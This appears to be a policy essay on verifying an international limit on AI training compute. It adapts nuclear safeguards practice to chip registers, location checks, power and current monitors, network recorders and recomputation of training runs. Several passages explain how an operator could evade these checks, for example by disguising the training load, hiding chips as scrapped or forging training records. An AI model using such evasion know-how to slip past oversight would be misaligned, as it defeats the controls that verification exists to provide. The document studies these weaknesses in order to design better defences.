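Receipts include anything the plant produces, and shipments include known losses and waste. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 2,000 kg, ships 1,900 kg and finds 597 kg at the end. According to its books, it should have 600 kg, so 3 kg are unaccounted for.

Those 3 kg may be measurement error rather than missing plutonium. Plutonium in a processing plant is often a liquid or a powder, and every measurement of it has an error. If each of the four figures has an independent error of 0.2%, the errors are 1.0, 4.0, 3.8 and 1.2 kg. The combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 5.7 kg, so a gap of 3 kg is unremarkable.

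The IAEA judges how large a gap matters by using the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material from which somebody could make a first nuclear bomb. It is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of the fissile isotope uranium-235. The agency aims to detect a loss of separated plutonium within about a month and a loss of low-enriched uranium within a year, because a state can turn plutonium into a weapon much faster.

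In the example, 8 kg is only 1.4 times the combined error. An inspector who wants a 95% chance of detecting a theft and at most a 5% chance of a false alarm can rely on the balance only for losses above about 3.3 times the error, or 19 kg. The problem is worse at larger plants. The Rokkasho plant in Japan was designed to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. At the 1% error that the IAEA expects for such plants, the annual balance would reliably reveal only losses above about 260 kg, enough for more than 30 bombs. The agency therefore has to supplement the accounts with cameras, seals and more frequent balances.

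Large gaps can also have innocent explanations. In 2003 Japan acknowledged a shortfall of 206 kg of plutonium that had built up since 1977 at its older plant at Tokai. After officials allowed for plutonium in the waste and for radioactive decay, 59 kg remained. Nobody has shown that any of it was stolen, but the accounts alone couldn't rule out theft.

The IAEA prepares a statistical evaluation for every plant that handles loose material and has more than one significant quantity in stock or passing through. Power reactors are simpler to check because their fuel comes in sealed assemblies with serial numbers, which inspectors can count. The count should match the records exactly. AI chips are much more like fuel assemblies than like loose material.

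### Euratom

In two regions, there is another layer of inspectors between the national authorities and the IAEA. The older one belongs to Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, which has existed since 1958. Plant operators in the European Union report directly to the European Commission, whose inspectors can enter any civil nuclear plant in any member state, even in France, which has nuclear weapons.

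The Commission can also warn a company, withdraw its nuclear material or put it under outside administration for up to four months. In 1990 it put a German fuel maker under administration after some of the company's uranium had gone to the United States unnoticed.

The IAEA receives its accounts from the Commission under a 1973 agreement. The two sides argued for years about whether IAEA inspectors should take their own measurements or mostly watch the Europeans take theirs. In 1992 they agreed to share instruments and divide the routine work to avoid duplication. The IAEA still has to verify the European findings and reach its own conclusion. National and regional authorities supply some of the cameras and analysis software for equipment they use jointly with the IAEA. The Commission is also helping the IAEA build a near-real-time monitoring system for Finland's underground spent-fuel store.

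Euratom is a useful precedent for AI because most of the plants it inspects belong to companies. If cluster owners reported directly to a regional body, any one government would have less opportunity to adjust the figures. But the EU's members had already agreed to a common market and common courts, and few other groups of states would give an outside body such power over their companies.

### Why Argentina and Brazil let each other in

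The Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), founded in 1991 and based in Rio de Janeiro, is a better precedent for rival states. Each country's inspectors check the other's plants. Most inspectors work for their own country's nuclear bodies and join ABACC only during missions. The agency's small permanent staff keeps the common accounts, plans the inspections and sends reports to the IAEA.

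Five months after founding ABACC, Argentina and Brazil signed an agreement with it and the IAEA. The IAEA gets its accounts from ABACC, and the two agencies often inspect together and share equipment, but each reaches its own conclusion. Argentina and Brazil needed the IAEA because other countries might otherwise have suspected them of covering for each other.

For years Argentina and Brazil had run nuclear programmes that outsiders could not fully inspect. Argentina revealed a secret uranium enrichment plant in 1983, and Brazil announced in 1987 that it could also enrich uranium. Each government told the other privately first. The presidents then toured each other's enrichment plants in 1987 and 1988, and technical staff began meeting regularly, so the two sides had several years of practice by the time the inspections started.

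Argentina and Brazil had long refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it permits five states to have nuclear weapons and forbids them to everyone else. Inspection under ABACC was easier to accept because each country had to show only what the other showed too. Their new civilian governments also wanted more control over their armed forces' nuclear projects, and supplier countries such as Germany were starting to refuse nuclear exports to states without full safeguards.

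ABACC also had to allow for industrial secrets. At its Resende plant, Brazil put panels around the centrifuges that enrich the uranium. The IAEA objected in 2004, and the two sides settled on a procedure that let inspectors check what went in and out without seeing the whole machine. A similar procedure could let inspectors of an AI cluster read the chips' serial numbers without learning what the chips were computing.

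American and Chinese inspectors could check each other's chip accounts in the same way, and equal treatment would probably appeal to both governments. But when Argentina and Brazil founded ABACC, their relations were improving, neither had built a bomb, and both had decided that they could do without one. The United States and China are still competing hard over AI and would start with much less trust than ABACC's founders had. Early inspections would therefore have to be limited to little more than counting chips.

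### A register of chips

A chip register would list every accelerator by serial number, with its model, owner, operator and location. The owner would report each purchase, move, sale and disposal to the national authority. Krawec proposes a confidential "Hardware Inventory Report" that would also cover ordinary processors, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment. The reference agreement could start with only accelerators, since a longer list would be harder to keep accurate and would reveal more about how a company builds its clusters. Krawec rates the feasibility of such reports as low for now, because no international body has the power to demand them.

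Suppose a state has 400,000 chips at the start of the year. During the year 60,000 arrive, 10,000 leave and 5,000 are scrapped, so 445,000 should remain. Inspectors could check each figure against a different record.

| Entry | Chips | What inspectors could compare it with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opening stock | 400,000 | Makers' past sales, old customs records and a first count |
| In | + 60,000 | Shipping records of foreign and domestic makers |
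| Out | − 10,000 | The registers of the receiving states |
| Scrapped | − 5,000 | The dead chips, or a witnessed destruction |
| On the books | 445,000 | A random check of serial numbers |

For the random check, inspectors draw serial numbers from the register and ask to see those chips. If 4,000 of the 445,000 are absent, each draw has a 0.9% chance of picking an absent one. The chance that n draws include no absent chip is about (1 − 0.009)^n, so a sample of about 330 has a 95% chance of including at least one absent chip. At a quarter of an hour per chip, that is about 80 hours of work, plus travel.

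| Chips absent | Share of the register | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40,000 | 9% | 32 |
| 4,000 | 0.9% | 330 |
| 400 | 0.09% | 3,300 |
| 40 | 0.009% | 32,000 |

The agreement would need its own significant quantity. About 32,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, could complete a run of 10^27 operations in a year, while 4,000 would take nearly eight years. Inspectors could detect the loss of 32,000 chips by checking about 40 serial numbers. A threshold of 4,000 would still be wise, because chips are getting faster, several owners could pool hidden chips, and the 330 checks a year it would require are affordable.

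These figures assume that every registered chip is either in its listed location or hidden. In a real register, some entries would be wrong. If an honest state had 0.5% of its chips listed in the wrong building, a sample of 330 would still include at least one of them about four times in five. Inspectors would have to trace each absent chip before drawing any conclusion. If they couldn't, they would need a sample of roughly 1,200 to tell an honest state with 0.5% errors from one where 4,000 chips were also missing. Clerical mistakes would affect a chip register much as measurement error affects plutonium accounts, though better record-keeping could reduce them.

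A competent cheat would report the 4,000 missing chips as scrapped or exported, so a random draw from the register would never select them. Inspectors therefore need to see the scrapped chips and match exports with another country's import records. They should also pick some chips off the racks and look them up in the register, which would reveal chips that had entered the country without a record. None of these checks would find a building that the state had never declared, so the remote search would still be necessary.

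### How chips differ from plutonium

Unlike nuclear material, chips don't evaporate, stick to pipes or decay, so inspectors can count them exactly. Only a few companies make chips, and their sales records give outsiders an independent estimate of how many exist, whereas uranium miners and reactor operators can produce new material inside the country that is keeping the accounts. The main exception is China's domestic chip makers, whose production records would need separate checks.

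The opening stock would be the hardest figure to establish. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 after secretly building and dismantling six bombs. To check the country's first declaration, the IAEA had to reconstruct the past output of South Africa's enrichment plants from old operating records. The agency took about two years to report that it had found no sign of missing material. Establishing the opening stock of chips would similarly require tracing the millions already in use, including those whose owners researchers have not identified.

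Smuggling makes old sales records less reliable. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) estimated that tens of thousands of chips evade American export controls each year. The Decoder reports that US prosecutors charged smuggling rings over attempts to export Nvidia chips worth more than $160 million to China. At about $30,000 a chip, that is around 5,000 chips, more than are missing in the example. The owner of a smuggled chip also has good reason not to register it, even in a state that wants to comply with the agreement.

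Operators install chips in servers of eight or racks of 72, and technicians swap boards when something fails, so a register of serial numbers would need regular corrections. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faulty chips interrupted the run 148 times in 54 days, equivalent to about six faults per 100 chips a year. At that rate, 445,000 chips would have about 27,000 faults a year. A restart fixes many faults, but if one in five led to a replacement, the register would need more than 5,000 corrections a year for repairs alone. Smugglers could also remove chips from their servers and sell them separately, so the serial number would have to be inside the chip as well as on the label.

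### Location checks by signal

Recent data-centre chips each hold a secret key for signing messages, so an inspector could check many chips without opening a server. The inspector sends a random number, the chip signs it, and the signature shows which chip replied.

The reply time limits how far away the chip can be. Light travels about 200 km through glass fibre in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 0.8 milliseconds is at most 80 km from the computer that sent the question. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for location checks, says this method can place a chip within about 50 miles (80 km) and needs only a software update. An operator can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away but can't make it seem nearer, unless somebody has extracted the key and is using it elsewhere.

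A signal check accurate to 50 miles can show that a chip has moved to another continent. It can't always identify the country, since Singapore is well within 50 miles of the large data centres in the Malaysian state of Johor. It also can't show whether a chip has moved to an undeclared building in the same city. A chip in a secret cluster would not respond to the check, and its owner could say it was broken or in storage. Signal checks would be most useful for narrowing down which chips inspectors should ask to see.

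### What law and industry have in place

The most important proposal in the United States is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. It would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. The Senate version would also require licence holders to report credible information that a chip is not at its licensed location.

In June 2026 the Michigan congressman Bill Huizenga proposed adding a version of the act to the annual defence bill (Huizenga 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). The amendment would let the Commerce Department choose between several methods, including periodic audits at the customer's site, statements from a trusted American company and signal checks. The department could also keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip that had gone abroad, and require designers, manufacturers and sellers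 to supply the information.

This would begin a register, but it would omit chips inside the United States, where most of the known computing power is. The Chinese government would see an American-held list of other countries' chips. Keeping the record would also be optional. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) argues that Congress should make it compulsory because it could later help to verify a treaty. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also points out that the text calls only for "periodic" inspections, and that an owner who knows the date can move chips before the auditors arrive. This criticism is fair, and the sampling arithmetic above also fails if owners have time to rearrange their stock. In November, negotiators were still discussing the act as part of the defence bill, with a final text due in December.

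The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether chip tracking is feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman and physicist who co-sponsors the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

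Existing products suggest that Foster is right, at least about identifying which country a chip is in. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that shows customers how their chips are performing at each site. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* quotes the company as saying that customers install it themselves and that it monitors the "health, integrity, and inventory" of their chips. Alphabet reportedly uses something similar to guard its own chips against theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. Large owners therefore already have much of the data for a register. But owners who run the software for their own benefit have no reason to falsify its data, so these products have not shown that the method works against someone trying to hide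 chips.

American export licensing is producing another partial record. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips that they know will go to a data centre serving Chinese companies above a certain size. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the limit as 12 million units of the government's measure of chip performance, or about 760 H100s. Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also adds licence requirements for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but exempts many sales to American-owned companies there if the exporter reports them. American officials will learn a good deal about who uses large foreign data centres, but much less about honest domestic owners.

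China has already objected to chips that report their location. In the summer of 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged location tracking and remote shutdown in the H20, a chip for the Chinese market (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Nvidia denied the allegation. Huizenga's text explicitly avoids directing the government to require a "kill switch", but Foster plans a stricter bill under which an advanced chip would need a valid licence before it could connect. Beijing is unlikely to accept a register that could also turn its chips off. An international system would need to separate counting chips from controlling them, and let Chinese engineers inspect the software.

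### Who could hold the register

In most countries, a regulator with legal power over nuclear plants keeps the national nuclear accounts. The body keeping a chip register would need the same kind of power over chip owners, who must report even when they would rather not. Most AI institutes lack that power, so they would be the wrong bodies to keep the register unless their governments changed the law.

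In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control agency that issued the November rule, is the natural choice to keep the national account. It already handles chip licences and would maintain the record under Huizenga's text, though Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes its resources as extremely constrained. The American AI institute is in the same department and could test the methods for reading serial numbers and checking locations. In China, the industry ministry has the necessary authority over manufacturers and data centres, and a research body could do the technical work.

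The European Commission is unusually well placed to keep such accounts, because it has both the AI Office and Euratom's inspectors. Britain left Euratom in 2020 and had to build its own nuclear accounting at the Office for Nuclear Regulation, so that office has recent experience of starting such a system. The UK AI Security Institute has more expertise in AI than that office and could advise on what to count. In Australia, the safeguards office that keeps the nuclear accounts could run the register with the AI institute's help.

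A government that owns large clusters, or is their main customer, shouldn't leave the register with the ministry that runs them. The IAEA judges nuclear accounts partly by whether the body keeping them is independent of the operator, and a foreign inspector would have good reason to do the same for chips. Even a separate regulator is part of the government under inspection, so the other parties would need the right to choose serial numbers from the register at short notice and see the matching chips.

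## Putting instruments in declared data centres

A chip register can show that a cluster holds the 100,000 accelerators its owner declared, but not what they have been computing. No inspectorate could keep people in every large cluster for the months a training run takes. The IAEA can't station people in every nuclear plant either, so it leaves instruments in the plants.

### What the IAEA leaves in a plant

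The simplest instrument is a seal. An inspector threads a wire through the lid of a container and locks the ends inside a metal cap. The inside of the cap has random marks, which the IAEA has already photographed. On a later visit the inspector cuts the wire and takes the cap back to Vienna, where technicians compare the marks with the photograph. A thief could easily cut the wire but would struggle to make a matching cap. Newer seals use a loop of optical fibre and record when somebody opens them.

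The IAEA also has more than a thousand cameras in nuclear plants. They take a picture every few minutes, and inspectors choose the interval so that nobody could move a heavy fuel container between two pictures. Where material moves too often for inspectors to watch, radiation detectors count it. For example, operators refuel Canada's CANDU reactors while they are running, often every day, and detectors along the route count the used fuel bundles that leave.

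Some instruments store their data until an inspector collects it, and others encrypt it and send it to Vienna. Remote transmission saves travel and quickly shows when a device has failed, but the host state has to agree to it.

Gaps in monitoring records can do lasting damage to verification. In February 2021 Iran stopped giving the IAEA the recordings from some of its cameras, including those in workshops that made centrifuge parts, and in June 2022 it removed 27 cameras. The IAEA later reported that it had lost track of how many centrifuges Iran had produced. At a large AI cluster, a four-month gap would be long enough for a whole undeclared training run.

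### Equipment that both sides use

Sharing equipment such as cameras between the IAEA and bodies like Euratom and ABACC costs less than installing two sets and is less trouble for the plant. But the IAEA can't simply trust data from a device that someone else supplied or maintains.

The main safeguard is a digital signature. Electronics close to the sensor sign each reading with a secret key stored inside a sealed housing. Both sides receive the signed data and can check the signature without knowing the key, so neither can alter the data without the other noticing. Each side can also put its own seal on the equipment cabinet, so neither can open it secretly. A signature proves only that the data came from the device, so the IAEA also has to test the equipment and check that nobody has tampered with the sensor or its cable.

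For AI, Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties use the same simple, open design, which they might develop together. To guard against backdoors, a cluster's owner could scan every device, take a random few apart, and physically limit how much data the devices can send. Inspectors could also read the logs on site while the owner watches, as they do at some nuclear plants.

Dismantling a random sample of devices protects the inspectors better than the owner, because an operator hiding a large training run would usually have to falsify many readings, whereas a spy might need only one bugged device. If someone dismantles 20 of 200 meters at random, the chance of finding an altered one is about 89% when 20 have been altered, but only 10% when one has. Harack and colleagues likewise argue that random inspection of chips works well when a cheat would have to alter many of them and badly when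 one is enough. So the owner has to rely mainly on controlling what leaves the building.

Cameras and seals could do much the same job in a data centre as in a nuclear plant. Most data centres already have security cameras, and Baker and colleagues suggest using tamper-evident ones to show that nobody has removed chips or interfered with the other instruments. Inspectors could also visit during construction to look for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does, and check later for unmetered power cables and generators.

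Repairs would be a nuisance because, at the replacement rate assumed earlier for the chip register, technicians would swap more than three chips a day in a cluster of 100,000. Harack and colleagues leave open how much it would cost to have inspectors present for every repair. Electronic seals on the racks would be cheaper, because inspectors could later compare the recorded openings with the repair log and the chip register.

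### Power at the site meter

A meter on a data centre's main supply measures how much power the whole site draws. Inspectors may be able to infer from the pattern of the load whether the chips are training a model. During training, thousands of chips together compute at high power, exchange results at lower power, and start again about once a second, so the site's load rises and falls with each cycle. Inference, in which a finished model answers users' requests, has no such common rhythm because requests arrive and finish at different times.

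In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether a meter could pick out this rhythm. They had no recordings from a real site, so they simulated one. In their model, one large job accounts for 90% of the AI load, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs share the rest. They tried to tell from the meter readings whether the large job was training or inference.

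The rhythm is hard to follow because it drifts. Every chip has to wait for the slowest one, so an overheated chip or a congested network link can slow the whole run for hours. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from sonar and from searches for gravitational waves. It works in three steps:

1. The software cuts a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. In each frame it measures how strongly the load fluctuates at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second.
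2. It looks for the path from frame to frame that follows the strongest fluctuations, with a penalty each time the path jumps to another frequency.
3. It raises an alarm if the path's average score is above a threshold.

A smooth path can follow the signal from training because it is strong and moves slowly between frequencies, but no smooth path can connect the scattered fluctuations from inference.

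With the threshold set to give false alarms in 1% of recordings, the method detected 96% to 100% of undisguised training, depending on how much the rhythm drifted. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% with no drift but only 23% with moderate drift.

A false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute recording would give an honest site about three false alarms a day, because a day has 288 five-minute periods. Kimpson and colleagues reduce this number by combining the evidence from successive recordings. With this combined test, only 3 of 2,000 simulated honest sites raised an alarm within a day.

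The meter can be simple, but it has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. When the simulated meter averaged over a full second, detection fell to 32%. Ordinary billing meters, which typically report every 15 or 30 minutes, are far too slow, but faster industrial meters are widely available. A site might need only a few, and each would produce a few megabytes of data a day even at 20 readings a second. Their cost would be negligible next to that of a 200 MW cluster.

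An operator may also try to disguise the rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues simulated eight kinds of disguise, most of which made little difference. The most effective hid training in 73% of five-minute recordings, but the combined test still caught 87% of runs disguised this way within a day. It would probably never have caught most of the rest, however long the monitoring lasted. The disguise also meant that a small model needed 93% more compute to reach the same quality. At that rate, a 10^27 run would use nearly 1,100 gigawatt-hours instead of 560. But the test model had only 30 million parameters, so the increase for a frontier model could be quite different.

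For the reference agreement, the meter's main weakness is that it detects a rhythm but not its cause. Large batches of inference and the chips' own power controls can produce a similar pattern. The method also can't measure the size of a training run, and the agreement allows any number of runs below the threshold without a declaration. An alarm would be useful evidence at a site that has declared only inference, but it would mean little at a site that trains small models every day. Some operators may also install batteries to smooth their load for the benefit of the grid, which could hide the signal. Inspectors would then need another meter between the batteries and the chips.

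### Current at a single chip

Inspectors could get much more detail by measuring each chip separately. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), Kimpson clamped a coil around a power cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current at about 200,000 readings a second. The chip ran a language model with 168 million parameters, again very small by current standards.

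Earlier experiments mostly taught software to recognise training from examples. According to Kimpson, one such system, by Gargiulo and Kulp, could tell training from other work with 97% accuracy but did worse against some disguises that weren't among its examples. Kimpson instead gave the software examples of only the declared work, in this case reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle, and it flagged anything else. Inspectors using this method don't have to guess how an operator might hide training, but they need a complete list of what the operator is allowed to run.

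The software examines five seconds of current at a time and raises an alarm when three out of five successive recordings look unusual. It flagged at least 99.9% of the recordings that contained training, including training under five kinds of disguise. Kimpson also left it running on a separate day, when 188 bursts of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, took place among the declared inference. The software detected them all, usually within about three seconds.

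The monitor raised one false alarm during 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours and ran inference for less than half an hour. The monitor raised no alarms during inference, though that period was too short to rule out a true rate of up to about six false alarms an hour.

False alarms would matter more in a large cluster. If each of 100,000 chips raised a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive more than 11,000 an hour. They would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for thousands of chips that depart from the declaration at the same time, for days. That seems workable in principle, because a few chips can't complete a run of close to 10^27 operations, but Kimpson tested only one chip.

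An alarm also doesn't mean that the operator was training a model. When the chip ran undeclared work that had nothing to do with AI, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. The monitor flagged all prompt reading when Kimpson left that activity out of the software's examples. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation and may have an innocent explanation. A company that often changes its models would probably cause many investigations unless it kept its declaration up to date.

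The recordings of declared work, called the reference, are the weakest part of the method. With a reference recorded on a single day, the monitor flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days, so inspectors should record over several days. They also have to witness the recording, because if the reference contains training, the monitor may treat training as normal and never raise an alarm. Inspectors should run known training jobs from time to time to check that the monitor still reacts. This test may not be enough, because a faulty monitor can catch an obvious training job and miss one that looks more like permitted work.

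Covering the world's data-centre chips in this way would take millions of sensors. Baker and colleagues suggest that one per rack might be enough if the parties accept less precision. A cluster of 100,000 chips in racks of 72 would then need about 1,400 sensors. Even at $1,000 per sensor including installation, one for every chip would cost $100 million, about 3% of the price of the chips at $30,000 each. Data storage would be a bigger problem. At Kimpson's recording rate, the readings would take up about 35 gigabytes a day per chip, or 3.5 million gigabytes for the cluster, so computers on site would have to analyse them and discard most of them.

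### How often honest work sets off the alarm

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) found that no published study had measured the false alarm rate of power-based detection of training. Ansari argued that researchers had to establish this rate before regulators could base decisions on power readings.

The two later studies fill only part of this gap. Kimpson and colleagues give false-alarm rates for a whole site, but they simulated the site and based their model of inference on their own assumptions. Kimpson's single-chip rates come from real hardware but cover very little inference. Neither study shows how often false alarms would occur in a working data centre with thousands of chips, many customers and daily repairs. Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure real training on many chips but don't yet have the equipment.

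An AI institute could help without waiting for a treaty. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer is publicly funded and has 5,448 Nvidia chips. If its operators recorded how much power it drew for a few months and logged every job, the UK AI Security Institute could publish how many false alarms legitimate jobs had caused. Other institutes could do the same at their own national computing centres, where the mix of jobs would be different.

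### Records of network traffic and chip activity

A network tap copies data as it passes between chips or servers. It can provide more specific evidence than a power meter, because the data include the instructions the chips are running and the updates they make to a model.

Baker and colleagues compare two places to put the taps. Taps between individual chips would capture nearly everything, but these links carry around a terabyte a second and are built into the manufacturers' own hardware, so engineers would have to redesign some of the most advanced equipment in the data centre. Taps between servers would be easier to add but would capture less. Even that traffic could fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so either kind of tap would have to keep a random sample and discard the rest.

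Nobody has yet found a reliable way to prove from such records that a cluster ran only the declared program, according to Baker and colleagues. They think that taps further from the chips may be more useful for supporting other checks. A tap also can't read encrypted traffic unless the operator shares the key with a secure device.

Harack and colleagues describe a scheme in which the network equipment stores only a cryptographic commitment, a short code calculated from the data. The code doesn't reveal the data, but any change to the data would produce a different code. The operator keeps the original data and, if inspectors later ask about a particular hour, has to produce data that match the codes from that hour. The scheme applies the idea behind the gateway, which covers traffic entering and leaving a cluster, to traffic inside the cluster as well. Each side could supply a recorder, and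 a trusted third party could supply another. If the recorders' codes differed, everybody would know that something was wrong.

These recorders wouldn't need the most advanced chips, so both sides could inspect them closely or build them together. Harack and colleagues think such devices might take only several months of focused work to design, build and deploy. That seems optimistic for equipment that American and Chinese engineers would both have to approve, and Harack and colleagues also say they don't know how difficult or expensive it would be to install the network recorders at scale.

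The AI chips also keep records of their activity. Ansari notes that Nvidia's H100 already counts operations, memory use and data transfers. Using these counters costs almost nothing, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, not to stop an operator from falsifying them. Kimpson reports that Rahman and Tajdari identified training from such readings with 98% accuracy, but that detection fell to as low as 43% when the training was disguised in the way hardest to detect. Ansari cites estimates that building tamper-resistant counters into new chips would take 18 months to four years, and that those chips would take another four years to become sufficiently widespread.

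The United States and China might not trust each other's counters. Harack and colleagues explain that nobody can fully inspect a finished advanced chip without destroying it, and that examining one chip doesn't prove that the next is identical. Cloud companies' billing records already show which customers used how many chips and for how long. A government could have these records falsified, but they would be a good starting point for a declaration, which inspectors could then compare with the meters.

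### Re-running a sample of the work

Inspectors can test a declared training run much more directly by recomputing parts of it. During training, the developer regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at that point. Inspectors choose pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random. For each pair, they train from the earlier checkpoint using the declared data and program, then check whether the result matches the later one.

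Suppose a developer divides a run of 10^27 operations into 10,000 equal segments, and a tenth of them are false. If inspectors re-run 30 segments at random, they have a 96% chance of including at least one false segment. This takes 3×10^24 operations, or 0.3% of the original run. A cluster of 1,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, could finish in 35 days, and the chips would cost around $30 million. If only 1% of the segments were false, the inspectors would need to re-run about 300, which would take the same cluster almost a year. The reference agreement concerns the overall size of a run, so the smaller sample would probably be enough.

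Even if the results match, the developer may not have carried out the work as declared. Baker and colleagues explain that inspectors also have to rule out records forged to look like a training run. One safeguard is to have the developer start from random values and use the data in a random order, without being able to choose either. Another is to check that the developer had no spare computing power to prepare false records. Researchers have tested such safeguards only in limited experiments, and new kinds of forgery may still defeat them.

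Modern training methods make this harder. In reinforcement learning, a model often generates its own data during training, so nobody can shuffle the data beforehand. Harack and colleagues add that their scheme alone can't verify computations that use outside tools such as the internet. Developers now routinely train AI agents with reinforcement learning and outside tools, so recomputation may cover less of their work than it would have a few years ago.

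### Why honest results can differ

Two computers can run the same program and get slightly different answers even when nobody has tampered with them, mainly because they round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with 1.00 + 0.004, it rounds the result to 1.00, and adding the other 0.004 still gives 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. AI chips add huge quantities of numbers in parallel, and the order can change from one run to the next.

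Baker and colleagues list several causes of such differences when a finished model answers requests, and a remedy for each.

| Cause | Remedy |
| --- | --- |
| The program uses random numbers | Record the starting value of the random-number generator and use it again |
| The model handles a request differently depending on which others it processes at the same time | Re-run the whole group of requests |
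| The chips add rounded numbers in a different order | Use whole-number arithmetic or a system that fixes the order |
| Two systems round numbers, or handle ones that are too large, in different ways | Agree on one procedure |
| A hardware error changes a number | Repeat the calculation |

Hardware errors are rare enough to deal with individually. Baker and colleagues cite studies that found maximum rates of one and 30 memory errors per billion hours of a device's operation. A 10^27 FLOP run on 100,000 chips takes about 278 million chip-hours, so even the higher rate would mean about eight errors per run.

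Training is harder to reproduce exactly, because each step starts from the result of the one before and small differences can grow. Exact reproduction is possible with the right equipment, since Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini models on a system designed to give identical results every time. On GPUs, the kind of chip that Nvidia makes, fixing the order of operations to get identical results usually slows training somewhat. Where results still vary, inspectors could re-run an honest segment several times to measure the normal variation, and accept any declared result within that range. In some small experiments, the normal variation was much smaller than the differences that false declarations caused. Shorter segments would also help because differences have less time to grow, but the developer would have to store more checkpoints.

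### A cluster that both sides trust

The inspectors can't do this work on the developer's own cluster, because the developer could interfere with the results. The developer, in turn, won't send a valuable model to a rival's laboratory. Baker and colleagues propose a small trusted cluster with two layers of security. The inspectors provide and operate the computers in an inner room. The developer's guards control the outer room, where they block wireless signals, search people as they leave, and let out only the agreed results.

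Harack and colleagues would have a neutral state or an international body control such a data centre. Both sides would inspect it, and nothing could enter or leave without their joint consent. Each side might also insist on the right to erase the computers' memory if anyone attacked the building. Several centres in different countries would be better than one, since no host could then extract favours by threatening to close its centre. Construction could begin immediately, but there is no publicly known way to secure such a building against the most capable states. Harack and colleagues consider the feasibility of these centres crucial to the future of AI verification.

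Choosing the chips would also be difficult. Inspectors can reproduce a run most closely on the kind of chip the developer used, but they may not trust that chip. American inspectors would worry about hidden functions in Huawei chips, as Chinese inspectors would with Nvidia chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that the developer also convert the program to run on chips the inspectors trust, so that they can compare the two results. The inspectors would have to allow for differences in rounding. Simulating the suspect chip in software would avoid the problem, but one expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed said it costs about 10,000 times as much.

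### Accounting for the remaining hours

Once inspectors have confirmed the declared runs, they can check whether the cluster had time for anything else. A cluster of 100,000 chips that runs all year provides 876 million chip-hours. Baker and colleagues calculate how many of these a declared run explains:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the program achieves. If each chip has a peak speed of 2×10^15 operations a second and runs at 50% utilisation, a training run of 10^27 operations uses 278 million chip-hours. The other 598 million would be enough for two more runs of the same size, so the operator has to account for them as inference, smaller training runs or idle time.

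The result depends heavily on utilisation, which outsiders can only estimate. If the developer achieved just 40%, the run took 347 million chip-hours, and inspectors who assumed 50% would find 69 million unexplained hours even at a site where the developer had been honest. If they assumed 40% and the developer achieved 50%, the developer would have 69 million hours to spare, enough for another 2.5×10^26 operations, or a quarter of the reference agreement's threshold. Inspectors could therefore use the accounts to detect a whole extra run of 10^27 operations fairly reliably, provided that they could also verify the inference, for which utilisation varies even more. The accounts would be much less reliable if a future treaty lowered the threshold tenfold.

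Power and current readings can narrow the estimate. They can show when chips were idle, and a more efficient training method would probably produce an unfamiliar pattern of current. Baker and colleagues still expect external instruments to work best where the parties can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing.

### Who should do which job

Harack and colleagues distinguish direct verification, in which a state or an international body inspects another state's activities itself, from indirect verification, in which an intermediary such as a national regulator inspects them. They cite national AI safety institutes as one possible intermediary. States that want to check others are likely to prefer direct verification because it gives more reliable information, while states under inspection are likely to prefer indirect verification because it protects their secrets. The verification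 work at a data centre is varied enough to use both.

| Job | Who could do it | How the others could check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Installing meters, cameras and seals | Host state's institute | Attend the installation and add their own seals |
| Calibrating and repairing instruments | Host state's institute | Bring their own meter and compare readings |
| Keeping the recordings | Host state's institute | Hold the codes that would expose any change |
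| Taking sample devices apart | Third state | Send their own engineers |
| Re-running training segments | Third state | Inspect the cluster and repeat some segments elsewhere |
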